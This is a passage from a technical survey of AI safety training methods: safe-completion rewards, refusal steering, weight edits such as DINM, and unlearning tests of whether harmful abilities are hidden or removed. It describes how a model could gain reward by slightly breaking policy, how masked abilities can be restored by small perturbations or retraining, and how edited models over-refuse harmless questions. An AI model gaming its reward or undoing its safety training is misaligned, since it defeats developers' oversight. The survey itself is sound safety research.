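Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge the request instead of its own answer. In their example, a user asks about the electrical circuit needed to ignite a fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, did the calculations when the question read like a technical exercise but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. GPT-5 did not give the figures even for the technical version. It pointed to professional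 standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers.

The training has two stages. The first resembles Reflection AI's training of Beam: a model consults OpenAI's policy on the relevant kind of harm to write answers, and the model in training learns from the safe ones without seeing the policy. Each response is a full answer, a partial answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

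$$r=h\cdot s$$

where *h* is the answer's helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. Suppose someone asks which methods car thieves use. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but no instructions. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
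|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for stealing a car | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A broad overview, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The full instructions receive a reward of zero, however helpful they are, and the bare refusal receives very little. This scoring corrects a bias that Zheng and colleagues found in the reward models used in training, which tend to undervalue partial answers. But as the last row shows, mild violations lower the safety score only a little, so a model can sometimes increase its reward by breaking the policy slightly if this makes its answer more helpful. Multiplying the two scores therefore does not guarantee strict adherence to the policy, which Yuan and colleagues describe as the aim.

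### OpenAI's two comparisons

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The controlled pair differed only in safety training, with one model trained to refuse and the other with safe-completions. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. This pair is more realistic, but GPT-5 is also a more capable model with different training data, so its results can't be attributed to better safety training alone.

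Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use four times. Another model graded the answers as safe or unsafe, then rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The table compares the models trained with safe-completions to the refusal-trained ones.

| Type of request | Controlled pair, safety | Controlled pair, helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking and o3, safety | GPT-5 Thinking and o3, helpfulness |
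|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The controlled pair supports the central claim, because safety improved on dual-use requests, where the user's intent is hardest to judge. The model trained with safe-completions was slightly less safe than its counterpart only on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly mild, which is what the reward formula would encourage.

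The large rise in helpfulness scores on malicious requests is less alarming than it sounds, because the grading scale gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety advice 2, and a concrete alternative 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two without giving any of the help the user wanted.

However, because helpfulness is scored only on safe answers, the method could make the model less useful to some professionals without lowering its helpfulness score. A licensed fireworks technician who asked about the ignition circuit would have got his calculations from o3 but not from GPT-5. If the grader counts o3's answer as unsafe, the average excludes its usefulness to him.

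A second evaluation partly answers this objection. OpenAI recruited outside reviewers to compare the models' answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illegal or dangerous activities. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They judged safety for themselves instead of applying OpenAI's policy, and compared helpfulness whether or not the answers were safe.

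| Reviewers' judgement | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers found the new answers clearly more helpful but only modestly safer. However, OpenAI was testing its own method, and general reviewers may overlook omissions that a fireworks technician would notice.

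The failures that remained were also less serious. Yuan and colleagues examined this most closely on 620 prompts about biological risks. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its lower share was not just the result of more mild failures. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts stayed the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

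### When a partial answer is still harmful

An independent test gives a less favourable picture of partial answers. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious request for each of 115 tasks, plus four rewordings of each dual-use request. They gave these to 20 models and sorted the answers to the dual-use requests by type.

| Type of answer | Share judged unsafe |
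|---|---|
| General information on the risky subject | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52.1% |

Vague answers can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. For example, a general explanation of why a certain lock fails may be enough for a burglar. General information was unsafe slightly more often than a direct answer, but the models chose how to respond and may have answered directly when a request seemed less dangerous. The difference therefore doesn't show that leaving out details makes an answer less safe. The same caution applies to the good result for safer versions of the task, although that gap is much larger.

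This matters for safe-completions because "high-level" guidance is one of the three responses that OpenAI trains its models to give. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, did have the highest score on a measure that counts helpfulness only when an answer is safe. On dual-use requests it scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.48. When it failed, though, it had often recognised the risk. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate, and GPT-5.4 usually chose a limited answer or a refusal. A corrector or an output filter has a second chance to catch such mistakes because it reads the finished draft.

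Small changes in wording can also still affect whether an answer is safe. Only 53% of the dual-use requests got a safe answer in all five wordings, while 21% got an unsafe answer every time and 25% got a mixture. Yuan and colleagues criticised refusal training for this kind of inconsistency, which persists in newer models.

GPT-5.4 wrote the requests behind these figures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and graded the answers, although both were also among the models tested. Human annotators approved nearly all the requests they reviewed. Skill at partial answers doesn't seem to carry over easily to pictures. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read both text and images, the GPT-5 family did best but gave safe completions in only 7.9% of cases.

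### Replacing the dangerous words

A more direct way to keep the useful part of a text is to find the words that make it unsafe and replace only those. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tried this with LLaDA-Guard, a classifier built on a masked diffusion model. Such a model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. LLaDA-Guard calculates how well the label "unsafe" explains a text *x* compared with the label "safe":

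$$S(x)=\log P(x\mid\text{unsafe})-\log P(x\mid\text{safe})$$

A positive score means that the text is probably unsafe. To find the words responsible, the program hides one token at a time and measures how far the score falls. If the score is 3.0 for the whole text, 0.5 with one token hidden and 2.9 with another hidden, the first token contributes 2.5 and the second only 0.1. The program then works as follows:

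1. It removes the tokens that contribute most to the unsafe score.
2. LLaDA-Guard fills the gaps with words that fit the label "safe".
3. Another classifier, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B, judges the new text.
4. If the text still counts as unsafe, the program replaces more tokens, until it reaches a set limit.

According to Qwen3Guard, 37.6% of the texts became safe with the lowest limit and 60.7% with the highest. The texts were users' requests, not models' answers, so the experiment does not show that the method can repair a harmful draft.

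The figures also don't show whether the new requests were useful, because Lek and colleagues did not measure whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Their example suggests that they may not. A request to describe the best ways "to cause the end of the world" became one to describe the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe." A model could answer the new request safely, but it is not what the user asked. Replacing words one at a time could do similar damage to the note about the tyres, where the right correction is to delete a whole sentence.

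The success rate is also inflated, because the program keeps trying until Qwen3Guard accepts a version, and Qwen3Guard will accept some by mistake. At the highest limit, the program converted 99% of one collection of requests, 55% of another and 17% of the third. These average 57.0%, not 60.7%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

Lek and colleagues call the rewriting a proof of concept. Finding the words that caused a refusal may be more useful than replacing them, since a program could show the user those words and let her reword her request. The researchers acknowledge that the same information would help an attacker get past the filter.

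### Adding something useful to a refusal

Another option is to make a refusal more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this by steering the model's internal signals as it writes. The method finds a direction for refusal by comparing the signals for harmful requests that the model refuses with those for harmful requests that it answers. It finds a second direction by comparing refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative with refusals that do neither, and then removes any overlap between the two directions.

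ALTSTEER steers only if the signals for a request already point towards refusal on average, so it leaves most ordinary requests alone. At token *i* of the answer, it changes the signals **a**<sub>i</sub> to

$$\mathbf a_i'=\mathbf a_i+\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\mathbf v_{\text{ref}}+\lambda_{\text{alt}}(i)\,\mathbf v_{\text{alt}}$$

where **v**<sub>ref</sub> is the refusal direction and **v**<sub>alt</sub> the direction for alternatives. For Llama 3.1, with answers of up to 512 tokens, the strengths are

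$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i)=1.5\left(1-\sqrt{i/512}\right),\qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i)=1+\sqrt{i/512}$$

The push towards refusal starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 by token 128 and ends at 0. The push towards alternatives starts at 1, reaches 1.5 by token 128 and ends at 2, so the answer tends to open with a refusal and then move on to safe suggestions. Switching abruptly from the refusal direction to the alternatives direction after the first sentence almost never produced an alternative.

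Kwon and colleagues tested the method on four sets of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The leakage rate is how often an answer that offers an alternative also contains harmful information.

| Model | Answers with an alternative | Leakage rate | Answers with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Pushed towards alternatives only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
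| With ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| With ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

ALTSTEER nearly tripled the share of safe alternatives from Llama 3.1 but made little difference to Qwen2.5, which already offered them. The leakage rate understates the downside on Llama 3.1 because it applies to many more answers after steering. Answers with both an alternative and harmful information rose from about 2% of all answers to about 13% (the product of the first two columns). Some of these might have been harmful without steering too, since the leakage rate leaves out answers that offer no alternative. Even so, expanding a refusal can do little to improve safety, because the refusal is already safe. When a correction to a harmful draft fails, it usually just leaves the existing harm in place, though it occasionally adds more.

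Kwon and colleagues also tested simple rewriting. They had Llama 3.1 answer normally, detected bare refusals with a list of typical phrases, and asked the model to rewrite those using one related safety guideline. This produced more answers that combined a refusal with an alternative than ALTSTEER did on three of the four test sets, and equalled it on the fourth. Rewriting needed an average of 1.6 model calls per request instead of one, but unlike ALTSTEER, it works through an API. They give no leakage rate for the rewritten refusals, so it is unclear which method is safer.

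### Matching the response to the request

Rewriting is best supported when the request is harmless and the harmful part of the draft can be removed, as in the note to the neighbour. Refusing would deny the user help with a harmless request because of the model's mistake.

For dual-use requests, concrete help with a safer task looks better than a refusal or a vague answer to the original question. An apprentice locksmith, for example, could get help choosing a course or understanding the parts of a lock, along with a plain statement of what the model left out and why. Professionals with a good reason to ask will still get less than they asked for. A company that can verify their identity could give them fuller answers, but a model that sees only the text of a request usually can't distinguish them from other users.

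An openly malicious request calls for a refusal. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse once a user states an intention to cause harm, even if it would normally provide the information. If someone asks for a note to frighten a neighbour, the model could decline and offer to write a firm complaint instead, which takes little effort and carries little risk. With more dangerous subjects, the leakage from Llama 3.1 is a reason to keep the alternative short or leave it out. None of these studies tested whether people with harmful aims accept the alternatives.

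Blocking makes the most sense for biological weapons and similar dangers. Some of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers about biology still had high potential for harm, and an output filter might stop them. To help innocent users understand what happened, the filter's notice can name the general subject without revealing which words triggered the block.

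## Does a weight edit remove harmful behaviour or hide it?

A corrector or an output filter leaves the model as likely as before to draft the next threat. A weight edit should do better, because it changes the model itself, and the scores suggest that it does. After one edit with DINM, the method that retrains part of a single layer, Mistral 7B answered 97% of new harmful requests safely, up from 47%. But three very different models could earn that score. Suppose an engineer has edited a model so that it stops threatening the neighbour:

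| State of the edited model | Answer to the test request | Effect of further training on threats |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is gone | A polite note | The model learns to threaten no faster than one that never knew how |
| The behaviour is present but not triggered | A polite note | The threats come back quickly |
| The model can no longer write | One word, over and over | Hard to predict |

A safety classifier scores all three models the same. A repetition detector can identify the one that no longer writes coherent text, but telling the other two apart requires looking inside them or training them further.

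### Safe because it says nothing

Dong and colleagues call an edit pseudo-detoxification when it makes a model's answers count as safe only because they no longer mean anything. In their example, a model asked how to hack a cash machine replied "Car. Car. Car. Car".

To find out how common this is, they edited six models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Ministral, Qwen2 and Qwen3. They used DINM and FT-M, a refined version of the simpler method that fine-tunes one layer. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer was safe. A separate program flagged an answer if one token dominated it, the same short sequences covered most of it, or it ended in a loop. Unsafe and repetitive answers both counted as failures. The real number of useless answers may be higher, because the program catches only extreme repetition and would miss fluent nonsense.

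In one comparison, six models received the same strong DINM edit. Unsafe answers largely disappeared, but only Qwen2 kept writing normally, and Llama 3, Ministral and Mistral produced almost nothing except repetition.

Dong and colleagues then varied the number of training steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. With Mistral, high learning rates eliminated nearly all unsafe answers but made the text highly repetitive. At lower rates, unsafe answers fell gradually as repetition rose, and the improvement levelled off while it was still small. The other models showed similar trends, again except for Qwen2 with DINM. Qwen2 did degenerate with FT-M, so its resistance depends on the editing method as well as the model.

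These results cast doubt on DINM's original scores, but they don't show how much of the improvement was false. Wang and colleagues, who designed DINM, had already noticed that edited models tended to repeat sentences. Their fluency score, based on short sequences of words, fell from 5.34 to 4.58 on Mistral and from 6.66 to 5.28 on Llama 2. We can't tell from these averages whether every answer became slightly more repetitive or a few collapsed into repetition.

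### Ten edits and nine languages

A developer who keeps finding new faults will want to edit the same model many times. Dong and colleagues simulated this by choosing ten harmful requests at random, using DINM to edit each model on these requests one after another, and testing the model on all ten after every edit.

| Model | Result as edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Failures fell steadily |
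| Qwen2 7B | Safety improved at first, then got worse after more than eight edits |
| Ministral 8B | No collapse, but more unsafe answers |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B | Severe repetition |

ROME, the method for rewriting facts, also broke down with repeated use, but that test involved 10,000 edits. With only ten requests, each answer changes the score by ten percentage points, and the researchers tried only one order. They reasonably argue that a sound method shouldn't depend on the order, but a different model might have done best on another ten requests. The collapse of three models is therefore better evidence than the success of Llama 2.

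The language test used 100 harmful requests translated from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. Each model was first edited and tested in the same language, then edited in English and tested in the others. Qwen2 with DINM was the only combination that worked consistently. Other models did much worse after DINM, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and editing made Ministral less safe in some languages.

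Two human annotators checked some of the results for Qwen2, which gives exact counts of unsafe answers out of 100:

| Edit | Language of the test | Unsafe, according to Gemini | Unsafe, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 84 | 88 |
| None | Chinese | 86 | 90 |
| DINM, in English | English | 7 | 3 |
| DINM, in Chinese | Chinese | 5 | 3 |
| DINM, in English | Chinese | 3 | 2 |
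| FT-M, in English | English | 31 | 29 |
| FT-M, in Chinese | Chinese | 82 | 82 |
| FT-M, in English | Chinese | 41 | 41 |

The English DINM edit protected Qwen2 against Chinese requests at least as well as the Chinese edit did. An edit that had only taught the model to spot certain English phrases could not have done this, so DINM must have changed something that Qwen2 uses in both languages. That could be its response to harm or a general readiness to refuse. A model that refused every request would have no failures by this count, and DINM did make Llama 2 and Mistral refuse harmless questions.

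The samples are small because each request needs its own edit. The tests of learning rates used 50 requests, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A fall from 84 unsafe answers to 7 is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between models could be.

### What preference training changes

Wang and colleagues designed DINM partly in response to a finding about preference training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had looked inside GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. They studied the feed-forward part of each layer, which adds up the contributions of thousands of small components:

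$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf x)=\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(\mathbf k_i\cdot\mathbf x)$$

Here **x** is the list of signals entering the feed-forward part. Each component has a key **k**<sub>i</sub>, which determines when it becomes active, and a value **v**<sub>i</sub>, which it adds to the signals. The function *σ* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

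Suppose a component whose value promotes swearwords has the key (2, 1). If the incoming signals are (1, 1), the match is 3, and the component adds three times its value. If training changes earlier layers so that the signals become (−2, 0), the match is −4 and the component adds almost nothing. The model stops swearing, even though the component's key and value are unchanged.

Lee, Bai and colleagues found that DPO worked much like this. They trained a classifier on the model's signals to find a direction for toxicity, then picked the 128 components whose values aligned most closely with it. Some promoted swearwords, and others promoted words such as "idiots" and "losers". DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic components almost unchanged. Tiny changes across the earlier layers added up to a shift that kept the signals away from those components. Making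 seven of them easier to trigger raised the score to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

Later work confirms that the ability survives but disputes how DPO suppresses it. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, studied GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each model without DPO, they set the 256 most toxic components to the activity levels those components had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these components, this should have removed most of the toxicity.

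| Model | Share of DPO's effect reproduced |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% |

The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of the components moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, so the reduction was the net effect. The researchers could match or beat DPO without any training by changing the activity of about half the components by 1% each, though this made the text slightly worse by one measure.

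Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the model could expose them. The evidence for masking is good, but they didn't test whether a disturbance anywhere would be enough. Changing seven components easily reversed the effect of training in GPT-2, where the toxic components mattered most. The same change might achieve much less in Llama 3.1, where those components account for very little of DPO's effect.

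### Did DINM erase anything?

Wang and colleagues hoped to avoid this weakness by editing the toxic weights directly. They used a similar classifier to compare Mistral before and after several kinds of training. Fine-tuning and DPO left the toxicity of the selected weights almost unchanged but shifted the signals flowing into them. DINM reduced the toxicity of the weights by 2.72% and did not shift the signals. Wang and colleagues infer that DINM partly erases toxicity that the other methods bypass, though they call this explanation hypothetical.

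The absence of a shift is weak evidence, because DINM changes only one grid of weights. For any given text, the signals that reach this grid are the same as before, so there would be no shift even if the edit had erased nothing.

A 2.72% reduction means that, by this measure, more than 97% of the toxicity remained in the edited weights, even though the model now answered nearly all harmful requests safely. A small reduction might be enough if it fell in exactly the right place. But DINM trains the model to apologise and refuse, and it may simply have made that response strong enough to override the harmful one. The classifier may also have missed some of the change, since it measures toxicity along a single direction.

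### Testing whether knowledge comes back

Researchers who study unlearning have better tests for this problem. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start with a strict definition. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different. If they would differ in a predictable way, the year is still in there somewhere, whether or not the model ever mentions it.

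Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another. If the remaining facts come back as well, the model must have kept them. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

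If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model scores 54%, the rate is 54/60, or 90%. The questions have four options, so a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still get about 25% right by guessing, which gives a rate of 42%. A high rate therefore somewhat overstates how much knowledge has returned.

Researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using facts the model had learned in pretraining, such as the dates of 20th-century events. After retraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. In one test, retraining brought back most of the dates even after unlearning strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on other material to 25%.

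The results were different for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning the model on the birth years of invented people. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods had removed nearly all of the information. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that researchers overestimate unlearning when they test it on facts they have taught the model themselves. It may also mean that harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning is easier to remove than harmful behaviour learned in pretraining, and a model learns most of its threats from web text during pretraining.

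### Identical answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why a model's answers can't establish whether a behaviour has been removed or hidden. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' output probabilities were almost identical, even for Korean text. Any test of the bilingual model's output on such text would have suggested that it had forgotten Korean.

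When the researchers trained both models on Korean, however, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, which they had trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three had given nearly the same answers before the Korean training, but only the bilingual model had kept something from its earlier training.

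This suggests a way to make unlearning last. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method, which only hid the unwanted ability, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student learned to match the unlearned model's outputs without access to the ability hidden in that model's weights. It relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

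Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, then repairs the damage by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, *β* sets its scale and *α* sets the fraction of each old weight to remove. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that receives noise of 0.30 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. A larger *α* slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data.

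That result comes from models that learned Korean or arithmetic, which are easy to separate from the rest of the training data. In Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of weapons-related knowledge but lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. A developer with more computing power might do better, but this experiment doesn't show that.

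According to *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates thirteen unlearning methods in AI agents, methods that change the weights rest on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions show what it still knows. Methods that intervene only while the model runs may suppress the output without removing the knowledge behind it. Training on filtered data avoids both problems, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the material that had been filtered out.

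### The case for hiding it

People who edit models can reply that hiding a behaviour is often enough. If a company offers a model only through a chat app, its users can't retrain it, so how quickly retraining would bring back the threats doesn't matter to them. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only making information hard enough to reach.

It is difficult to know when hidden behaviour is hard enough to recover. Users can still try new wordings, and after the DINM edit, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of requests that combined a new question with a new attack. Deeb and Roger also point to an unlearning method that withstood many automated attacks before people got past it by hand. Hiding the behaviour is not enough if a model's weights are published, because anyone can retrain it. Even a company that keeps its weights private may accidentally weaken the edit by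 fine-tuning the model for some harmless purpose.

The comparison in which Llama 3, Ministral and Mistral collapsed exaggerates the danger of a single careful edit, because an editor can avoid settings that make a model repeat "car". When Dong and colleagues looked for the settings with the fewest failures, they chose a learning rate for these three models that was a tenth of the one in that comparison. For Mistral, they also cut the number of steps from ten to two.

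Even with carefully tuned settings, repeated edits made three of the six models degenerate in the test with ten requests. The settings also worked less well in English when some requests came from a different collection, which matters because a developer can't retune an edit for every request that users will send.

A better argument for hiding some kinds of behaviour is that nobody wants them gone altogether. A novelist may need a villain who threatens to damage his neighbour's car, and a model that can no longer write threats can't help her. In such cases, the edit should leave the ability in place and change when the model uses it. This argument doesn't apply to instructions for making a weapon.

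### What would show real removal

A convincing test would have to rule out each of the other explanations:

1. Researchers read the edited model's answers to harmful and harmless requests, to check that it still writes properly and doesn't refuse everything.
2. They train a comparison model of the same design on data without the harmful material.
3. They give both models the same further training on harmful examples, with several learning rates, and measure how quickly the behaviour appears on examples they held back.

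If the edited model learns the harmful behaviour no faster than the comparison model at any learning rate, the edit has probably removed that behaviour. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues appear to have retrained a model after editing it with DINM, so there is no direct evidence that the edit's effect would last.

Training a comparison model is affordable at the scale of Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiments, which used language models with 100 million weights, but most researchers who want to test a large model can't afford it. Deeb and Roger's method avoids this expense for facts, but it doesn't work for threats, because threats are not independent of each other in the way that dates are. Training on threats about tyres would teach almost any model something about making threats about windows, whether or not it had known how before.

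If O'Brien and colleagues are right to suspect that filtering doesn't prevent toxicity, the comparison model may also learn to threaten very quickly, even though it has never read a threat. An edited model that is just as easy to retrain into threatening the neighbour could then pass the test.

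## What each method costs in general ability

A model revised to stop making threats may also become worse at arithmetic. It may refuse harmless requests, write clumsily, work poorly for speakers of some dialects, or take twice as long to answer. These problems don't always occur together. For example, a safety prompt can make a model refuse more requests without slowing it down, and a corrector can delay every answer but leave the model's knowledge unchanged.

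Weight edits pose the greatest risk to ordinary performance, and most of the evidence about that risk comes from edits to facts.

### The damage from repeated edits

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA and Llama 2. They used ROME and MEMIT, the two methods for rewriting facts, as well as MEND and KN. MEND trains a second network to turn a correction into a change of weights, and KN ("knowledge neurons") alters the individual components most closely linked to a fact. The researchers then tested the models on eight tasks unrelated to the edited facts, including arithmetic, summarising and judging the sentiment of a sentence.

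Scores fluctuated but generally fell as edits accumulated. Editing more facts in a single batch also usually did more harm. A single KN edit brought LLaMA's scores close to zero on every task, although it changed less than 1% of the weights.

Gu and colleagues blame overfitting, in which an edit fits the new fact so closely that the weights serve everything else less well. For each weight *W<sub>ij</sub>* in an edited grid, they calculated the relative size of the change:

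$$\delta_{ij}=\left|\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|$$

These are the results for ROME on GPT-2 XL:

| Edits | Weights changed by more than 7.7% | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

One remedy, RECT, keeps the largest relative weight changes from an edit and cancels the rest. Suppose an edit moves one weight from 0.10 to 0.12 and another from 2.00 to 2.10. The relative changes are 0.2 and 0.05, so RECT would cancel the second change first, although it is larger in absolute terms.

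Keeping the top 40% of changes preserved more than 94% of the edits' success and protected unrelated facts better than the full edits. Keeping only 20% could remove part of the correction. RECT also reduced the damage to most of the general tasks, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues don't know whether it works for larger numbers of edits. RECT's success is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a smaller change to the weights would probably do less harm whatever the cause.

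### Models that fall silent

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, made far more edits, one after another. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. PMET is a method similar to MEMIT.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 50 edits | Llama 2 7B, 100 edits | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 edits | Mistral 7B, 50 edits | Mistral 7B, 100 edits |
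|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| ROME | 27.0% | 0.1% | Not tested | 38.6% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% | 62.1% | 24.6% |
| PMET | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| KN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores 0% has stopped giving usable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models responded to any prompt with an empty string or random characters, which the researchers call the muting effect. Meng and colleagues had used MEMIT to store 10,000 facts in GPT-J as a batch with little harm, so much of the problem seems to come from making the edits one at a time.

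Editing can cause a model to make mistakes well before it stops producing output. One arithmetic problem was to find a program's total downloads over three months, given monthly figures of 60, 180 and 126. Llama 2 correctly answered 366 after ten ROME edits, but after 50 it multiplied 3 by 3 and answered 9. After 50 MEMIT edits, it left out the first month and answered 306. After 100 MEMIT edits, its accuracy on a set of such problems had fallen by almost a third, from 14.4% to 9.9%, while its MMLU score had dropped by less than two points. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that editing harms different abilities about equally.

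Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that most methods are safe only for a few dozen edits. That is a reasonable warning, but an engineer can't assume that an edit count that is safe for one model is safe for another. PMET left Llama 2 almost unharmed after 1,000 edits, but Mistral stopped producing output after 20.

Their claim that larger models resist damage better is weaker still. They tested six models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion weights. After ten ROME edits, the two smallest scored 0% on MMLU, the models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights scored 25.5% and 22.7%, and the two largest scored 1.9% and 2.6%. All six scored below 1% on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks. The paper also reports identical MEMIT results for two models of different sizes, which is probably a copying error.

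Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, showed no consistent advantage either. After 100 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral still scored 18.8% and the base version 0%, but with MEMIT it scored 0% and the base version 24.6%.

Editing is fairly quick. Making 100 edits to Llama 2 took about 2 minutes with MEND, 17 with ROME and 40 with MEMIT, not counting preparation such as training MEND's second network. Methods that add parts to a model instead of changing its weights can make it slower to run. SERAC, the system of stored corrections with a second model, doesn't work with some of the software that companies use to run models quickly. Running MMLU on Llama 2 took 103 minutes with such software and 840 minutes without it.

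### From facts to threats

Neither study tested edits meant to prevent harmful answers. DINM, which trains part of one layer so that the model gives a safe answer, changes the same kind of grid as ROME. Three of Dong and colleagues' six models became severely repetitive within ten DINM edits, while Llama 2 and Mistral showed no clear loss on general tests after ten ROME edits. A model may therefore tolerate fewer safety edits than factual ones. But the studies used different tests, and Llama 2 did not become severely repetitive after ten DINM edits either.

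A developer might need fewer safety edits, though, because a single DINM edit also changes how the model responds to requests about other kinds of harm. Subtracting a toxic task vector or projecting out a toxic direction is normally a one-time change, so the number of edits a model can take before it degrades is mostly irrelevant to those methods.

A safety edit needs to have a broad effect, which is also its main danger. An edit that makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris has failed if it also changes where the model places other buildings. But an edit that stops a model from writing threats has to affect letters that nobody has written yet, and it can easily change harmless letters too. A developer could accept a strong edit more easily if it took effect only on harmful requests.

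### Using the edit only when it is needed

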